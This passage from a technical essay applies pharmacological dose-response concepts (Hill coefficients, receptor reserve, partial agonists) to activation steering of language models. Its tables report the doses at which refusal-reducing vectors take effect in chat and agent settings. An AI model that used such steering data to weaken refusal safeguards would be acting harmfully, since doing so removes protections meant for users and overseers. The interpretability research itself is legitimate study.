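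Blas and colleagues also varied how many tokens received the vector. They added it at every generated token, every second, every third or every fourth, each time raising the dose until the text lost its fluency. Steering every token gave the strongest effects in all the models they analysed, followed by steering every second token. A dose therefore has two parts, the size of the push and the number of positions that receive it, much as a drug's effect can depend on both its concentration and the length of exposure. Bodin and colleagues steered the last prompt token and every generated one, while other experimenters also steer the rest of the prompt, so displacements of the same size in these studies are different doses.

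Dose as a share of activation length is a reasonable unit for a first comparison between layers, provided the token positions are the same and the angle is also reported. But none of these studies fitted half-maximal doses at several layers of one model, so nobody has shown that this unit ranks layers reliably.

### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Comparing one vector at one layer in two settings avoids many of these problems, because the vector's length and the layer stay fixed. Pinto made this comparison for refusal. In the chat setting, the model received only a request. In the agent setting, it received the same wording inside instructions for working in steps with tools, and the tools returned fixed dummy results. The table gives the fitted midpoints for seven of the eight combinations of model and task, leaving out the OLMo curve that Pinto discarded.

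| Model | Aim of the vector | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Shift, with 95% interval | Agent as share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | More refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.01 (0.78 to 1.27) | 121% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 (−7.9 to −3.2) | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 (−15.8 to −4.6) | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 63% |
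| Gemma-3-12B | More refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to +0.8) | 99% |
| Starling-7B | Less refusal | 7.3 | 6.9 | −0.4 (−1.2 to +0.5) | 95% |

Llama's midpoint was at a larger dose as an agent than in chat. The midpoints for OLMo, Gemma and both Qwen2.5-7B vectors were at smaller doses as agents, and the Qwen2.5-3B midpoint was nearly the same in both settings. Pinto left Starling out of the main conclusions because at least one of its midpoints was above the dose at which the vector no longer separated the two settings better than random vectors did.

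The last column is the most useful for comparing rows because it divides one midpoint by the other, which cancels the unit. Gemma's shift of −886 is 72 times as large as the shift of −12.4 for the Qwen2.5-7B vector that increases refusal, but both agents reached the midpoint at just over 60% of the chat dose.

### Why the gain at one dose crosses 1

As the first section described, the gain at a single dose (the agent effect divided by the chat effect) crossed 1 in all five combinations that Pinto scored. An invented example shows how this can happen even if the vector acts equally strongly in both settings.

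Suppose each unit of dose adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal in both settings, but the unsteered model refuses 12% of requests in chat and 5% as an agent. The agent's curve is then the chat curve moved about one unit to the right.

| Dose | Rise in chat | Rise in agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points | 7 points | 0.48 |
| 4 | 76 points | 68 points | 0.90 |
| 8 | 88 points | 95 points | 1.08 |

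At low doses, the refusal rate rises less in the agent setting because the agent starts further from refusing. At high doses, the rate is close to 100% in both settings, so the rise is larger for the agent, which started lower. Testing only dose 1 would therefore suggest that the agent setting halves the effect of steering, while testing only dose 8 would suggest that it slightly strengthens the effect.

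Near the ceiling, curves whose midpoints shifted in opposite directions can also have similar gains. At dose 9, Llama had a gain of 1.00 (0.99 to 1.02). At dose 53, the Qwen2.5-7B vector for more refusal had a gain of 1.04 (1.00 to 1.08). The intervals overlap, although Llama's midpoint moved up and Qwen's moved down. Pinto found this pair by searching 80 combinations of curves and doses with opposite shifts, of which nine had overlapping intervals, so the pair is an example of what can happen rather than evidence that it is common.

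Averaging over doses doesn't solve the problem. The gain based on the area under Llama's two curves was 0.97, with an interval entirely below 1, but the gain at the highest dose was 1.11, with an interval entirely above 1. The same outputs can therefore be used to argue that the agent setting weakens steering or that it strengthens it.

### Equal upper limits without equal efficacy

The fitted upper limits in the two settings agreed within 0.013, on a scale where 1 is 100%. Pinto argues that this agreement does not show that only potency changed and efficacy stayed the same, because the limit of a percentage is often just the end of the scale. A vector that removes refusal drives the refusal rate toward zero in both settings, so the two floors agree however much refusal there was to remove. For the OLMo vector, the fitted limits were identical to four decimal places, but the effect it could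 deliver in practice differed by 17.8 percentage points between the settings.

A better test of what changed compares two ways of turning the chat curve into the agent curve, a horizontal change that moves or stretches the dose axis and a vertical change that rescales the response. With equal numbers of parameters, the horizontal model had the lower AIC in all five combinations that Pinto tested, by margins from 9.8 to 348. Shifting the chat curve along the dose axis, without stretching it, captured a median of 95% of the improvement in fit from allowing the two settings to differ.

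Removing the highest doses, where the vector no longer separated the settings better than random vectors did, weakens the result. The horizontal model then did better in four of five combinations, and its lead was clearly above zero in only three. The vertical model did better for OLMo, but the interval for its lead included zero. The evidence favours a horizontal shift but depends partly on the doses where readings are least reliable.

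In three of the five combinations, the shift between the chat and agent curves at 75% of the response differed from the shift at 25% by more than chance would explain. If the agent curve were the chat curve moved sideways, the shift would be the same at every response level. A single number for the change in potency therefore leaves out part of the difference between the curves.

### Explanations that failed

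Activation length is the simplest explanation for the shifts, but it does not account for them on its own. Pinto measured the lengths in five combinations and found the agent's activations 9% to 14% shorter than the chat ones. The same dose is a larger share of a shorter activation, so the midpoint should be lower in the agent for every model. Llama's midpoint rose instead, and those of OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B fell by much more than 14%.

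The formula from Aparin and Gaintseva shows why starting angle is a better candidate. In Llama, the cosine between the unsteered activation and the refusal vector was −0.33 in chat and −0.18 in the agent. The agent's activations started closer to the refusal direction, so they should have needed less steering. Combining length and starting angle, Pinto calculated that Llama's agent midpoint should be about 60% of the chat midpoint, but the measured value was 121%. The prediction failed in three of five combinations. It had the wrong sign in two, was too small in two, and was too large in one. Pinto measured the angles only at the last prompt token, although the vector acted at every position, so angles elsewhere in the text may still have an effect.

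In Llama, each unit of dose moved the activations 19% further in the agent than in chat, so measuring dose by delivered displacement increases Llama's shift from 1.0 to 2.1 rather than explaining it. In one Qwen2.5-7B combination, delivery differed by only 2.5%, far too little to explain why the midpoint fell by almost two thirds. These measurements cover three combinations in two models, at one dose each.

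A change in baseline would fit the Llama results. The shift between Llama's curves is smaller at high response levels than at low ones, so the agent curve is steeper. If both curves are plain logistics from 0% to 100%, each unit of dose adds more log-odds in the agent, which is consistent with the greater delivery. The agent's midpoint can then be higher only if the unsteered agent starts further from refusing. The vector therefore became more potent as measured by slope but less potent as measured by midpoint. This explanation is inferred from the shape of the fit, and Pinto notes that a midpoint combines the effects of dose and baseline.

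Two other differences between the settings also do not fully explain the shift. An agent prompt is several times as long as a chat prompt, so the vector acts on more tokens. When Pinto matched the steered positions, the shift kept its sign, and the extra positions accounted for a minority of it. The vectors also came from chat prompts, so they might suit chat better. When Pinto extracted new vectors from agent prompts in one model, the shift kept its sign in every comparison that met the study's rules.

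### How far the result for settings can be trusted

The claim that midpoints can move in either direction depends on the Llama result. Pinto's main analysis fitted the whole grid of doses, but two of the preregistered plans called for excluding doses at or above the limit set by the random-vector check. Without those doses, Llama's shift becomes +1.35, with an interval from −0.03 to +1.59. This is still positive but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

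Pinto's rules for admitting curves also made upward shifts harder to observe than downward ones, because a vector that needs a much larger dose in the agent is more likely to reach the coherence limit before its midpoint. Finding only one upward shift among five models therefore doesn't mean that upward shifts are rare.

Some of the shift could also come from a difference other than format, because the chat instructions included a sentence encouraging compliance that the agent instructions lacked. Pinto designed an experiment to edit the agent format while keeping the task fixed, but a preliminary check showed that the experiment couldn't rank the edits, and it was never run. The evidence also covers only one behaviour, and each vector was applied at only one layer.

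Comparing settings is still the best-supported use of midpoints so far. For a given vector and layer, the ratio of the two midpoints has no unit. Four of the seven combinations show a large fall, with an interval far from zero. An engineer can use the ratio to adjust the dose when moving from chat to an agent, but it has to be measured again for each model and doesn't explain why the dose must change.

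### Models

Across the six combinations behind Pinto's main results, the largest chat midpoint was 479 times the smallest. Dividing each midpoint by its model's typical activation length reduced this ratio to 21.7, still above the limit of 10 that Pinto had set in advance as the test of a common scale. Without the Gemma model family, the normalised midpoints differed by a factor of only 2.7 and would have passed.

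Gemma's activation lengths did not vary unusually in this experiment (their standard deviation was 5% of the average), so noisy length measurements are an unlikely cause. Dividing by activation length removes much of the difference between models, but the rest could come from the vector, the layer, the baseline or the model itself.

Even when two models share the same base, which one has the higher flip dose can depend on the unit. The table shows the median flip doses that Bodin and colleagues found on harmful requests from HarmBench, using vectors from their whole pool of examples.

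| Unit | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Model that looks easier to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal dose | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Displacement | 6.8 | 5.7 | Llama |
| Raw coefficient | 1.55 | 1.59 | Tülu, slightly |

Model-specific units can also produce spurious patterns. In a companion analysis, Pinto compared two estimates of each shift and found that, across seven combinations, their disagreement correlated at 0.89 with the gap between the plateaus. The correlation was only 0.32 when the disagreement was expressed as a fraction of the shift, because the higher figure mostly reflected which models had long dose axes.

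An attempt to predict shifts for new models also failed. Pinto had a quick measure of how sensitive a model's next-token probabilities are to a push along the vector. It had ranked the shifts of four models perfectly, then those of five. Before running the Gemma sweep, Pinto registered a prediction that Gemma's shift would be positive and, relative to its dose range, larger than Llama's. A formula fitted to the earlier models predicted +56, but the measured shift was −886. Perfect rankings of so few models are weak evidence, especially when the measure was chosen because it ranked them correctly.

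Half-maximal doses therefore can't yet be used to rank models by how easily steering changes them. Ratios of doses within each model are easier to compare across models. One such ratio is the agent midpoint divided by the chat midpoint. Another is the dose at which half of the outputs become incoherent, divided by the half-maximal dose for the behaviour. This second ratio has no unit and resembles the safety margin that pharmacologists calculate for drugs. Pinto's data contain both doses for many curves, and in nine of ten cases the behaviour's midpoint was clearly lower.

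## Does a steep curve mean that parts of the model cooperate?

Steepness alone is poor evidence that parts of a model cooperate. Biochemists can infer something about cooperation from a large Hill coefficient, but only under assumptions about binding that steering doesn't meet. A steering curve can be steep because the behaviour is rare without steering, because the first few words of an answer determine the rest, or because later layers respond in jumps. It can also be shallow even when the model's behaviour switches abruptly on every prompt. A more direct test is to compare the effects of steering two parts of the model separately and together.

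### Haemoglobin's four sites

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has four sites that each hold one oxygen molecule. When one site binds oxygen, the others bind it more readily, which biochemists call cooperativity. In *Q&A*, a 2009 primer on cooperativity, Ferrell explains why this is useful. The oxygen pressure is about 100 torr in the lungs and 20 torr in the tissues. Without cooperativity (n = 1), at most 38% of the sites could pick up oxygen in the lungs and release it in the tissues. With n = 2.7, the maximum is about 80%.

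Hill's derivation assumes that all four oxygen molecules attach to hemoglobin at once. In that case n would be 4, but measured curves give about 2.7 or 2.8. Ferrell calls the assumption unrealistic, and the equation doesn't follow without it.

Two later models fit the data very well. In the model of Koshland, Némethy and Filmer, each bound oxygen changes the shape of neighbouring parts of the protein, which then bind oxygen more easily. In the model of Monod, Wyman and Changeux, all four parts switch together between a shape that binds oxygen weakly and one that binds it strongly, and each bound oxygen makes the strongly binding shape more likely. Ferrell writes that the shape of the curve is almost never enough to choose between the two models. Observing single molecules gives better evidence. For example, the nicotinic receptor has several binding sites, but its channel switches between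 only two levels of conductance, as the model of Monod, Wyman and Changeux predicts.

Parts can also cooperate without making the curve steeper. Once one of an antibody's two arms has attached to a bacterium with a repeating surface pattern, the other attaches much more easily because its target is already close. The binding curve still looks like an Emax curve with n = 1. Conversely, Ferrell lists signalling mechanisms that produce steep curves without any communication between binding sites.

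### Why n is a lower bound and not a count

At equilibrium, the binding curve of a protein with m sites is a ratio of two polynomials of degree m in the dose. Partly filled proteins make the curve shallower, so it is steepest when almost every protein is either empty or full. The terms for partly filled proteins are then negligible, and the curve is a Hill curve with n = m. A coefficient of 2.8 therefore implies at least three sites, and haemoglobin has four.

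Martinez-Corral, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *The Hill function is the universal Hopfield barrier for sharpness*, prove a version of this limit for any system at thermodynamic equilibrium, however many shapes or helper molecules it has. They assume that the molecules bind one at a time and that binding doesn't use up the supply. They measure sharpness by the curve's maximum slope and the dose at which it occurs. Either can exceed its value for the Hill curve with n = m, but not both. A system that uses energy can exceed the limit, so a curve that is too steep for its known sites is evidence of energy use.

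Biologists have applied this limit to Hunchback, a gene in fruit fly embryos that responds to the protein Bicoid. *Allosteric conformational ensembles have unlimited capacity for integrating information* gives Hill coefficients between 4 and 8 for this response. The gene's control region probably has six binding sites for Bicoid, which would limit the coefficient to 6 at equilibrium. Reaching 6 would require interactions among larger groups of sites, not just pairs, and reaching 8 would require more sites or a supply of energy.

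This reasoning doesn't apply to steering, because an added vector doesn't bind to anything. A logistic steering curve with a baseline of 0.1% has a local Hill coefficient of 6.9. An equilibrium binding curve that steep would require at least seven binding sites, yet the experimenter may have added only one vector at one layer.

Even for binding, n needs to be interpreted with caution. Weiss (1997), in *The Hill equation revisited*, writes that n accurately estimates the number of sites only when positive cooperativity is strong, and that it is better understood as an "interaction" coefficient. Di Biasio, Barra and colleagues (2018), in *Mean-field cooperativity in chemical kinetics*, write that n describes the whole system and doesn't uniquely determine how much one filled site affects the next. *Quantification of Enzyme–Inhibitor Pharmacological Actions* states that n gives no information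 about how an enzyme changes shape. *Input-output relations in biological systems* cites a review of six mechanisms that can raise n above 1 in simple chemical reactions.

The coefficient also depends on which input and output the experimenter plots. Belgacem gives the example of the *lac* genes, which bacteria use to digest lactose. The coefficient of 2 to 3 that biologists often quote for them describes how the genes respond to a chemical that releases a repressor protein from the DNA. The repressor binds to a single DNA site with a coefficient of 1. A plot of refusals against steering strength likewise covers every step between the added vector and the finished text, so its steepness can't be attributed to one layer or circuit.

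### Steepness from the baseline and the text

A low baseline is enough to produce a large n, as the earlier formula showed. Text generation can make the curve even steeper, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the model opens with an apology, for example, it will probably go on to refuse.

Suppose that an answer follows the majority of its first five choices, and that each choice independently favours the behaviour with the same probability. The behaviour then appears in 16% of answers if that probability is 30%, and in 84% if it is 70%. Near the midpoint, the log-odds for the whole answer rise 1.9 times as fast as those for a single choice, so n is nearly twice as large for the answer as for a single choice, although nothing in the network has changed. If the answer depended only on its first token, its curve would be no steeper than the curve for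 that token.

If the model always picks the most likely next token and the scoring is yes/no, each prompt scores either 0 or 1 at a given dose, however smoothly the underlying probabilities change. The share of answers showing the behaviour then shows only how many prompts have switched by each dose.

For example, suppose each answer depends on one token, whose unsteered log-odds are normally distributed across prompts with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2. Each unit of dose adds 1 to the log-odds, and a prompt switches when they reach zero. About 10% of prompts have switched by dose 3.4 and 90% by dose 8.6, which gives an n of 4.8. A vector half as strong doubles every switching dose but leaves n at 4.8. In this example, n measures how much the prompts differ and provides no information about the vector or its circuit.

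A method from biophysics could show whether answers are settled early. Franco-Oñate, Parmeggiani and colleagues (2023), in *Signature of (anti)cooperativity in the stochastic fluctuations of small systems*, point out that the number of filled sites fluctuates more when the sites cooperate than when they are independent, even if the average is the same. If half of 13 sites are filled on average, the filled share has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points when the sites are independent. When they cooperate strongly, it approaches 50 points, because nearly all the sites are empty or nearly all are full. Franco-Oñate and colleagues used this difference to estimate the attraction between the parts that drive a bacterium's rotating tail.

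The same calculation could apply to 13-sentence answers sampled repeatedly from one prompt, at a dose where half of the sentences show the behaviour. If the percentage of sentences showing the behaviour had a standard deviation across answers near 14 points, that would suggest that the sentences vary independently. A standard deviation near 50 points would suggest that each answer shows the behaviour in all or none of its sentences. This would detect dependence between sentences, which is different from cooperation between circuits.

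### Jumps in later layers

Theories of steering that predict a logistic curve assume that log-odds rise smoothly with dose, but later layers may respond in jumps. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for pairs of prompts. They replaced one prompt's activation with a mixture of the two, shifting the mixture from one to the other in small steps, and measured how far the last layer's output moved.

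For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output barely changed near either prompt's activation and jumped in between. For similar prompts, it changed almost linearly. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions changed in much the same way, so the jump also affects which word the model predicts. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains "stable regions", within which small changes have little effect.

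In 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and after more training. Untrained models responded almost linearly. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign while the activation crossed what looked like one boundary. Many units therefore change together at a jump, but we can't tell from the steepness how many change, or whether they influence one another.

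If steering pushes an activation across such a boundary, the log-odds for that prompt will be flat, then steep, then flat again, and n will be large. It is uncertain how often this happens in ordinary steering. Janiak and colleagues moved between the activations of two real prompts, while a steering vector may point in a different direction. They also mostly changed the activation after the first layer, whereas many experimenters steer near the middle of the model. When they made the change after the seventh layer of a 28-layer model, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

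Later work supports the idea that models resist small changes. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found "activation plateaus", where small changes have little effect, in six models. One was Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their own results. A model seems to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap slightly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus help prevent this overlap from causing interference. A steering curve could then be flat at low doses because the model suppresses a small push in the same way.

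Thresholds in accuracy are weaker evidence. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models answered simple comprehension questions perfectly until the disturbance to their activations exceeded some strength. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it could show such a threshold even if the log-odds of the right answer fell linearly with the strength of the disturbance. A model that starts with log-odds of 10 stays almost perfect until the disturbance has removed most of that margin.

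### How averaging hides abrupt switches

Averaging can also make a curve look gradual when every individual response is abrupt. James Ferrell and Eric Machleder (1998) demonstrated this in a classic experiment on immature frog eggs, described in Swain Lab's *Positive feedback and bistability in MAP kinase pathways generates memory*. The hormone progesterone makes these eggs mature by activating an enzyme called MAPK. MAPK activation measured in groups of 11 to 39 eggs rose gradually with the progesterone dose, with an n of about 1.

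They then measured 190 treated eggs one at a time. In every egg, MAPK activation was either above 90% of the maximum or below 10%. They calculated that n for a single egg must be at least 42. The average looked gradual because different eggs switched at different doses.

When they injected a protein that activates the enzyme more directly, the average curve was much steeper, but the inferred n for a single egg was about 35, similar to the value for the hormone. The average curve was therefore steeper mostly because the eggs varied less in their sensitivity to the protein than to the hormone, not because each egg switched more abruptly.

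The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Suppose every prompt switches abruptly from 0 to 1 at its own dose, and the natural logarithms of those doses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average response is the share of prompts that have switched. On the log-dose axis, 10% have switched at 1.28σ below the midpoint and 90% at 1.28σ above it, so the two doses differ by a factor of e^(2.56σ). For a Hill curve that factor is 81^(1/n). Setting the two equal gives

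$$n = \frac{\ln 81}{2.56\,\sigma} \approx \frac{1.7}{\sigma}$$

Matching the slopes at the midpoint instead gives 1.6/σ, so the choice of method makes little difference.

| Spread σ of log switching doses | Range that includes about two thirds of prompts | n of the average curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 5.5 times below to 5.5 times above the median | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 2.3 times below to 2.3 times above | 2.0 |
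| 0.4 | 1.5 times below to 1.5 times above | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times below to 1.1 times above | 17 |

In all four rows, each prompt switches all at once. Only the differences between prompts change from row to row, yet a pharmacologist would see no cooperativity in the first row and an extreme amount in the last.

If the prompts respond more gradually, each with its own Hill coefficient h, the average is shallower still. Approximating each Hill curve by a normal distribution on the log-dose axis gives

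$$\frac{1}{n^2} \approx \frac{1}{h^2} + \left(\frac{\sigma}{1.7}\right)^2$$

With σ = 0.85, prompts with h = 3 give an average n of about 1.7, and perfectly abrupt prompts give 2.0. Few sweeps could measure that difference. Averaging over different switching doses can only lower n, so a steep average shows that individual prompts tend to respond steeply, but not why. We can infer little about individual prompts from a shallow average.

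Looking at single outputs, as Ferrell and Machleder looked at single eggs, isn't enough for a model that always picks the most likely token. According to Stanford University's *Cell Fate, Biochemical Switches, and Xenopus Oocyte Maturation*, one egg contains about 180 billion MAPK molecules, so it could in principle have almost any level of activity. Finding only high and low levels in eggs was therefore informative, whereas a yes/no score for a single output can't have intermediate values.

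The equivalent in a model is to measure each prompt at several closely spaced doses, recording either the log-odds of the behaviour or the share of many sampled answers that show it. Bodin and colleagues searched for the lowest dose that flips each prompt, which gives an estimate of σ. Comparing that estimate with the n of the average curve would show how much of the curve's shape comes from differences between prompts.

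### Steering two sites together

To test whether two parts of a model interact, an experimenter can steer at site A alone, at site B alone, and at both together. The sites could be two layers, two attention heads (components that move information between tokens), or two directions at the same layer. If Δ is the change in log-odds from the unsteered model, the interaction is

$$I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

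The table shows three possible outcomes when A and B each add 2 to the log-odds on their own.

| Outcome | Change in log-odds, A and B together | I | Behaviour rate from a 1% baseline | Behaviour rate from a 50% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | +4 | 0 | 36% | 98% |
| Synergistic | +6 | +2 | 80% | 99.8% |
| Redundant | +2 | −2 | 7% | 88% |

Two sites whose effects add in log-odds can appear to cooperate or to be redundant when the effects are measured in percentage points. From a 1% baseline, each site alone raises the rate by 6 percentage points and the two together raise it by 35, which looks like strong cooperation. From a 50% baseline, each site alone raises the rate by 38 points and the two together raise it by only 48, which looks like redundancy.

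The interaction has to be calculated for each prompt before averaging. In the earlier example of two prompts with unsteered log-odds of −6 and −2, suppose that steering at A or B alone adds 2 to each prompt's log-odds and steering at both adds 4. The average probability is 6% without steering, 26% with either site alone and 50% with both. Converting these averages to log-odds gives a change of 1.7 for each site alone and 2.7 for both, which implies an interaction of −0.6 even though the interaction in each prompt is zero.

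A positive interaction could also come from a dose-response curve that bends upward at each site separately. If doubling the dose at A alone raises the log-odds by 6 instead of 4, a change of +6 from A and B together is not evidence that the two sites cooperate. The experiment therefore needs runs with A alone at double dose and runs with B alone at double dose. These runs also help when A and B use the same direction at different layers, because the residual stream carries the first steering vector forward and the second adds to it, much like a larger dose at one site.

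Normalisation can make independent effects look redundant. In the simplified model used earlier, where the log-odds depend linearly on the rescaled activation, suppose two vectors at right angles each have half the length of the activation, and the baseline is 50%. Together they change the log-odds by 9% less than the sum of their separate effects, because adding each vector makes the rescaling shrink the other. Replacing B with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the shortfall comes from length alone. Smaller doses reduce the problem, although large doses at both sites are useful for studying ceilings.

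The nearest published design to this test is the study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. They turned activations at an early layer toward one direction, toward another, and toward mixtures of the two, while keeping the activation's length fixed. The directions were differences of means for concepts such as wealth and gender. For each, they found the smallest angle at which the activations near the end of the network moved by more than a set distance. They described the results with

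$$\left(\frac{x_1}{d_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{x_2}{d_2}\right)^p = 1$$

where x₁ and x₂ are the pushes along the two directions, and d₁ and d₂ are the pushes that reach the threshold alone. If the two pushes could replace each other unit for unit, p would be 1, and half of each separate push would be enough. If only the total length mattered, p would be 2, and an equal combination would need 71% of each. They measured a p of about 2.3 for the concept directions, which corresponds to 74% of each. Random directions gave a p of about 2.

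A push along a mixture of two concepts therefore has to be about 5% longer than a push along either one to have the same effect, which is the opposite of synergy, at least for this readout. The difference is small but was consistent across six models, and it suggests that the network is more sensitive to concept directions than to mixtures of them.

The result doesn't show whether steering effects add in log-odds. The main measurement was how far activations moved, and the sizes of two changes at right angles don't add even when the changes are independent. The two directions also represented different concepts. In one example, steering along both produced text about poverty with feminine wording, so both effects were present, but they didn't contribute to the same behaviour. A test of cooperation would need to use two directions or sites that promote the same behaviour, such as refusal vectors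 at two layers, and measure the log-odds of that behaviour for each prompt.

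## What does a partial agonist's ceiling show in pharmacology?

A partial agonist's ceiling shows that the drug has a smaller maximum effect than another drug acting on the same receptors, in one tissue and on one readout. It doesn't show how well the drug activates each receptor, because the ceiling also depends on how many receptors the tissue has and how strongly its cells amplify the receptors' signal. Many tissues have more receptors than they need for a full response. In those tissues, destroying some receptors raises EC50 well before it noticeably lowers the ceiling.

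### Binding and effect

An agonist is a drug that activates a receptor, while an antagonist binds to the receptor without activating it. Some agonists, called partial agonists, have a lower maximum effect than others, however large the dose. This conflicts with the pharmacologist A. J. Clark's assumption in the 1920s that an agonist's effect is proportional to the number of occupied receptors. Under that assumption, every agonist should reach the same ceiling, because a large enough dose of any of them fills all the receptors.

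E. J. Ariëns described this difference in 1954 with a number he called intrinsic activity, the effect per drug-receptor complex. It is zero for a drug with no visible effect, one for a drug that produces the tissue's full response, and in between for a partial agonist. According to *New concepts in pharmacological efficacy at 7TM receptors* (Kenakin, 2012), Ariëns pointed out that this number describes the molecule only if the response is proportional to receptor occupancy.

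In 1956 R. P. Stephenson dropped that condition. He had tested a series of closely related compounds on guinea pig intestine and found that some with nearly equal potency had different ceilings. He proposed that

$$\text{response} = f(e\,p)$$

where p is the share of receptors that the drug occupies, e is the drug's efficacy, and f is an unknown function that is the same for every agonist in the tissue. Pharmacologists also use "efficacy" loosely for the height of the ceiling, but Stephenson's e describes what each occupied receptor contributes.

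Suppose the response equals e·p, up to a maximum of 1. A drug with an e of 20 gives the full response by occupying 5% of the receptors, while a drug with an e of 1 has to occupy all of them. Both have an intrinsic activity of 1, although the first is 20 times as effective per receptor. Colquhoun (2005), in *Stephenson, affinity and efficacy in 2005*, recalls heated arguments in Edinburgh over the two approaches. He writes that Ariëns's approach could not account for tissues with more receptors than they need, and that the Dutch group eventually agreed.

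### The operational model

Black and Leff replaced Stephenson's unknown function with an explicit one in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism* (1983). In the simplest case, their model has two steps that both level off. The drug first occupies receptors, and the occupied receptors then produce the effect:

$$AR = \frac{R_T\,A}{K_A + A} \qquad\qquad E = \frac{E_m\,AR}{K_E + AR}$$

A is the concentration of the drug, R_T is the total concentration of receptors, and AR is the concentration of occupied ones. K_A is the drug concentration that fills half of the receptors, so a small K_A means high affinity. E is the response, and E_m is the largest response that the system can give to any agonist. K_E is the concentration of occupied receptors that produces half of E_m. Substituting the first equation into the second, and writing τ for R_T/K_E, gives

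$$E = \frac{E_m\,\tau\,A}{K_A + A(1+\tau)}$$

This is an Emax curve with

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{E_m\,\tau}{1+\tau} \qquad\qquad EC_{50} = \frac{K_A}{1+\tau}$$

The number τ increases with the number of receptors and with the effectiveness of each occupied receptor. GraphPad, a maker of curve-fitting software, explains that when τ is 10, occupying 10% of the receptors gives half of the maximal response. When τ is 1, all of the receptors must be occupied to give half of the maximal response.

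### Receptor reserve

Both formulas contain τ, so losing receptors changes both the ceiling and EC50, but not at the same time. The table shows how they change as an experimenter destroys more and more receptors, for a drug whose τ starts at 10, with an E_m of 100% and a K_A of 100 units.

| Receptors left | τ | Ceiling | EC50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 83% | 16.7 |
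| 20% | 2 | 67% | 33 |
| 10% | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% | 91 |

Losing half of the receptors lowers the ceiling by only 8 percentage points but nearly doubles EC50. As the share of receptors remaining drops from 10% to 1%, the ceiling falls by more than four fifths, while EC50 less than doubles because it can never exceed K_A. When there is spare capacity, receptor loss therefore reduces potency first and lowers the ceiling substantially only later. With a τ of 1,000, losing half of the receptors would double EC50 but lower the ceiling only from 99.9% to 99.8%, a drop that few experiments could detect.

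Pharmacologists call this spare capacity receptor reserve. *Methodical Challenges and a Possible Resolution in the Assessment of Receptor Reserve* describes it as the resistance of the maximal response to a loss of working receptors. Buchwald (2025) argues in *Quantification of signal amplification for receptors* that the older term "spare receptors" is misleading because the tissue has no separate pool of unused receptors. Receptors that seem spare at high doses still contribute to the response at low doses. In the table's example, destroying half of the receptors cuts the response to one unit of the drug from 9.0% to 4.7%.

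The reserve can be large. Buchwald cites experiments in which histamine made guinea pig intestine contract almost fully while occupying about 2% of its receptors. In rat heart, adrenaline produced half of its maximal increase in contraction at a similar occupancy. In the operational model, the heart result corresponds to a τ of about 50, so destroying half of the heart's receptors would lower the ceiling only from 98% to 96%.

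### Full in one tissue, partial in another

Noradrenaline is a full agonist in two rat muscles, the anococcygeus and the vas deferens. Kenakin reports that oxymetazoline, which acts on the same type of receptor, is a full agonist in the anococcygeus but a partial agonist in the vas deferens. The operational model allows for this difference without any change in the drug.

Suppose noradrenaline is always 20 times as effective per occupied receptor as oxymetazoline. In a tissue with many receptors, their τ values might be 1,000 and 50, giving ceilings of 99.9% and 98%. In a tissue with a fiftieth as many receptors, the τ values would be 20 and 1, giving ceilings of 95% and 50%. The ratio of the two τ values is 20 in both tissues, so pharmacologists prefer to compare drugs by such ratios rather than by ceilings. According to Kenakin, the ratio stays the same across tissues only if the response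 always rises with receptor activation.

A ceiling can also make a weak agonist look much stronger than it is. In rat aorta, oxymetazoline's ceiling was 73% of that of phenylephrine, a full agonist, and the two drugs had similar affinities. But phenylephrine reached half of its own maximal effect at about a twelfth of the concentration that fills half of the receptors, and oxymetazoline at more than a third. Buchwald used the ceilings and these ratios to estimate that oxymetazoline has only about 15% of phenylephrine's efficacy.

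A partial agonist's ceiling depends on the readout as much as on the tissue. Methacholine acts on the M3 receptor. Its ceiling for G-protein activation, an early step in the signalling pathway, was 66% of that of oxotremorine-M, a full agonist. Methacholine gave a full response for calcium release, a later step in the same pathway, because amplification between the two steps made up for its weaker activation of the receptor.

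Under the official definition that Buchwald quotes, a drug is partial only if another agonist produces a larger effect through the same receptors in the same tissue. Without that comparison, a low ceiling might just be the tissue's maximum response. Conversely, IUPAC, the international chemistry union, warns in its definition of efficacy that cells used for drug screening often have so many receptors that differences among full agonists disappear.

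### Two kinds of antagonist

A competitive antagonist binds reversibly to the same site as the agonist, so a large enough dose of the agonist can displace it. Rang (2006), in *The receptor concept*, traces the analysis of this competition from the curves that Clark and J. H. Gaddum measured in 1926 to Heinz Schild's "dose ratio" of 1947, the factor by which the antagonist raises the agonist dose needed for a given response. If B is the antagonist's concentration and K_B is the concentration that would fill half of the receptors on its own, then

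$$\text{dose ratio} = 1 + \frac{B}{K_B}$$

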